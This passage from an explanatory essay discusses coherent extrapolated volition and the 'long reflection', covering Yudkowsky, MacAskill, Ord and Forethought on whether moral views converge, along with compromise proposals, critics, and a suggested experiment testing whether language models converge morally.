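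Yudkowsky didn't assume that more extrapolation is always better, so his plan tracks how unpredictable the result is, how far it contradicts itself, and how hard it would be to explain to the person today. Suppose our distant future selves have an 80 percent chance of caring enormously about cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That wouldn't justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it might justify stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes. The plan therefore gives distant reflection more weight when it is used to prevent an action than when it is used to require one. If the results become too chaotic, the AI is supposed to stop or ask its programmers rather than guess.

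Critics doubt that there would be enough overlap. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a large random pattern in a mathematical game would eventually die out. It is hard to say what either would want after growing up further with the other. Yudkowsky himself thought that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different stable results, and he would accept any of them "as long as we end up in a Nice Place to Live". That is sensible, but people would have to judge which places are nice using the values they have now.

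In the "long reflection," a whole civilization takes on the task. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* credits MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord with popularizing the idea. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and then spend a very long time working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other galaxies. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill imagines 10,000 years of debate among ten billion people, or even a million years of philosophy. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, 10,000 years is the same share of that time as seven hours of an 80-year life.

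In these interviews, MacAskill wanted AI systems to supply arguments and perhaps new moral experiences, while people kept the final judgment, at least at first. He hoped that well-informed people with so much time would converge on the right answer if there was one. If they didn't, he said, he would be more doubtful that one exists. This is a reasonable test, but agreement would be harder to interpret than disagreement. People might agree because they had pressured one another to conform, or because one idea was so persuasive that nobody could give it up. Similar training might also explain why reasoning slightly reduced disagreement between language models in Madur's experiment.

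In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord allows that convergence may be impossible and that reason may be unable to settle some disputes. By 2025, MacAskill had also become doubtful about convergence. Forethought argues that people's present agreement is a poor guide to what they would believe after long reflection. Almost everyone values health and wealth, partly because they help with nearly any goal. Once technology can provide plenty of both, people will have to decide what to use them for. Someone who wants constant bliss and someone who wants people to achieve their aims might then want very different worlds.

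Forethought compares the moral reflection people have done so far to walking 10 meters from a shared starting point. The walkers are still close together, but they may not be after 100 miles. If their directions differ by one degree, two walkers are 17 centimeters apart after 10 meters and about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. The comparison assumes that nothing draws people's views together as they reflect further.

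Better advisers wouldn't necessarily lead people to agree either. Forethought expects that advanced AI could run billions of simulated reflections for each person, each lasting millions of years. This should remove many factual mistakes and plain errors in reasoning, which cause much of today's moral disagreement. But people might begin with different values, choose different ways of reflecting, or ignore the result. For example, a man buying his partner a birthday present may suspect that after countless years of ethical thought he would spend the money on strangers, but he will probably still buy the present.

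MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore put more hope in compromise. If most people wanted a fairly ordinary utopia and a minority wanted as much total happiness as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority could take the other galaxies within reach. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted without persuading the other. The plan still requires some people to care about what is actually best, but it doesn't require long reflection to make everyone agree.

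Other critics of the long reflection think it wouldn't happen or wouldn't work. Commenters in the forum discussion *robin hanson on the long reflection* call the idea impractical without major changes in how people behave, and worry that its conclusions would arrive too late to matter. Some critics argue that war, trade and scarcity have forced people to keep their beliefs in touch with reality, and that a civilization without such pressure might reason its way into nonsense. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, argues that most terrible futures would come about by accident, before careful people had any control over events, so planning for careful reflection does little to prevent them.

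Researchers could try a smaller version of the long reflection with current models. They could give separate runs of one model the same moral questions in different orders and see whether its answers became more alike as it reasoned for longer. If they did, researchers could repeat the test with models that different companies had trained to hold clearly different values. Agreement between those models would be much better evidence of convergence than agreement between runs of one model.
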